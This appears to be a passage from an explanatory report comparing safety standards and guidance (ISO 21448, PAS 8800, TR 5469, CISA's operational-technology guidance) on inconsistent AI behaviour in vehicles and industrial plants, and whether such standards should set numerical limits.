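Functional safety traditionally deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error, but a detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448 addresses this gap by setting requirements for the safety of the intended functionality, including the limits of what a system can do. ISO/IEC notes that one annex deals with machine learning. The standard also describes ways to choose test scenarios, such as at random within limits, according to how often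 conditions occur, or with extra weight on the most important cases.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It includes general requirements, a reference safety life cycle for AI and a section on developing AI in repeated rounds. That section matters for consistency because each round can produce a model that behaves differently.

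ISO is already reworking the 2024 text. ISO/IEC/ITU's *New work items* (2026) lists proposals, registered on 10 February 2026, for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements. Carmakers that build their processes around the 2024 text should expect changes.

Regulators can also act once inconsistent behaviour appears on the road. The Waymo and Tesla recalls in the United States did not depend on a numerical limit on inconsistency, because the behaviour was plainly dangerous. But a recall comes after the public has been exposed to the risk.

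### Industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs plants, power grids and water systems. The partners come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance does not override existing law.

Its firmest statement, quoted earlier, is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up plausible but false information. Running a language model in a deterministic mode would not resolve this concern, since the model could make up the same false reading every time.

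The statement does not rule out every trained model. CISA notes that some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. For AI that controls equipment directly, its main recommendations are to:

- limit active control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them
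- make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds in advance for switching back, based on performance and safety
- test the system away from the live plant first, including how quickly it responds
- log inputs, outputs and times, so that engineers can trace the AI's decisions later.

The operator has to choose the thresholds. For a distillation column like the one at ENEOS, the operator could require a return to the conventional controller if the model reverses a valve setting more than three times in an hour while the instrument readings are steady. This would limit inconsistency directly, and the operator could check it from the logs.

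CISA also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. When real faults are rare, even a false-alarm rate that looks low can make a plant less safe, because operators may stop responding to alarms. For example, if a model checks 100 pumps once a day, gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, and one pump a month develops a fault, operators will see about 30 false alarms for each real one.

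Human involvement works much better for slow processes, such as adjusting a valve every 15 minutes, than for driving. People can also make things worse by intervening, as in ISO/IEC's example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice and takes over because the automated car seems too cautious. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so if a plant depends on manual control, its operators have to keep practising it.

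The guidance also asks buyers to require in their contracts that suppliers explain which AI features a product contains, report any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch those features off. This helps a plant that can't examine the model itself, although a small operator may have little power to negotiate.

### Should a standard set a number?

The documents differ more in what they cover than in how they treat inconsistency:

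| Document | Covers | Status | Approach to unsteady behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Published 2024, descriptive | Asks whether results are stable; the maker sets the pass mark |
| TS 22440 | The same field | Part 3 in committee draft in April 2026 | Adds requirements, for use with existing standards |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Published 2022, a full standard | Adds requirements on the limits of what a system can do |
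| PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024, revision proposed | Organises safety work around a life cycle for AI |
| CISA guidance | Industrial plants | Published 2025, voluntary | Asks for thresholds and a way back; the operator sets the values |

Inspectors can check a fixed numerical limit, and buyers can use it to compare products. It also stops a maker from lowering the pass mark after seeing the results. But an unsafe system can easily meet a single limit. A detector that always misses the same pedestrian could pass a limit on flicker, as could one smoothed so heavily that it reacts half a second late. ISO/IEC warns that any metric leaves out information and can hide safety problems. A limit would have to combine several measures, such as the longest gap in detection, the share of pedestrians missed and the time to react.

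The same required process can work for a robot arm, a car and a chemical plant, while a single limit on output variation would be unlikely to suit all three. It can also reveal causes of inconsistency that an output test would miss, such as a supplier changing a kernel library. However, a maker can complete every step and still produce a machine that behaves inconsistently. An assessor may learn more from good records about the maker's organisation than about the machine.

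Makers and operators often know best how much inconsistency a particular machine can tolerate. A detector that drops an object for 0.3 seconds may be harmless on a slow warehouse robot and dangerous on a car at 70 mph. But strict limits also burden them. Before the Tempe crash, Uber chose a one-second delay for emergency braking, and no outside rule required the company to justify that choice.

A stronger option would be to set a performance requirement for the whole machine. A regulator could pick three cars of one model at random and require each to stop for a moving dummy in all ten trials. A car would probably fail if its outputs flickered, it reacted late or it consistently missed the dummy, whatever the cause. The Tesla that hit the cones in every trial would have failed a test of this kind, even though two other cars of the same model passed.

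Such a test can find only common failures. Even after thirty trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%, while the braking example above allowed one failure in 100,000 situations. No test track can check a rate that low, so a regulator would still have to rely on simulation, evidence from the manufacturer's process and data from cars in use.
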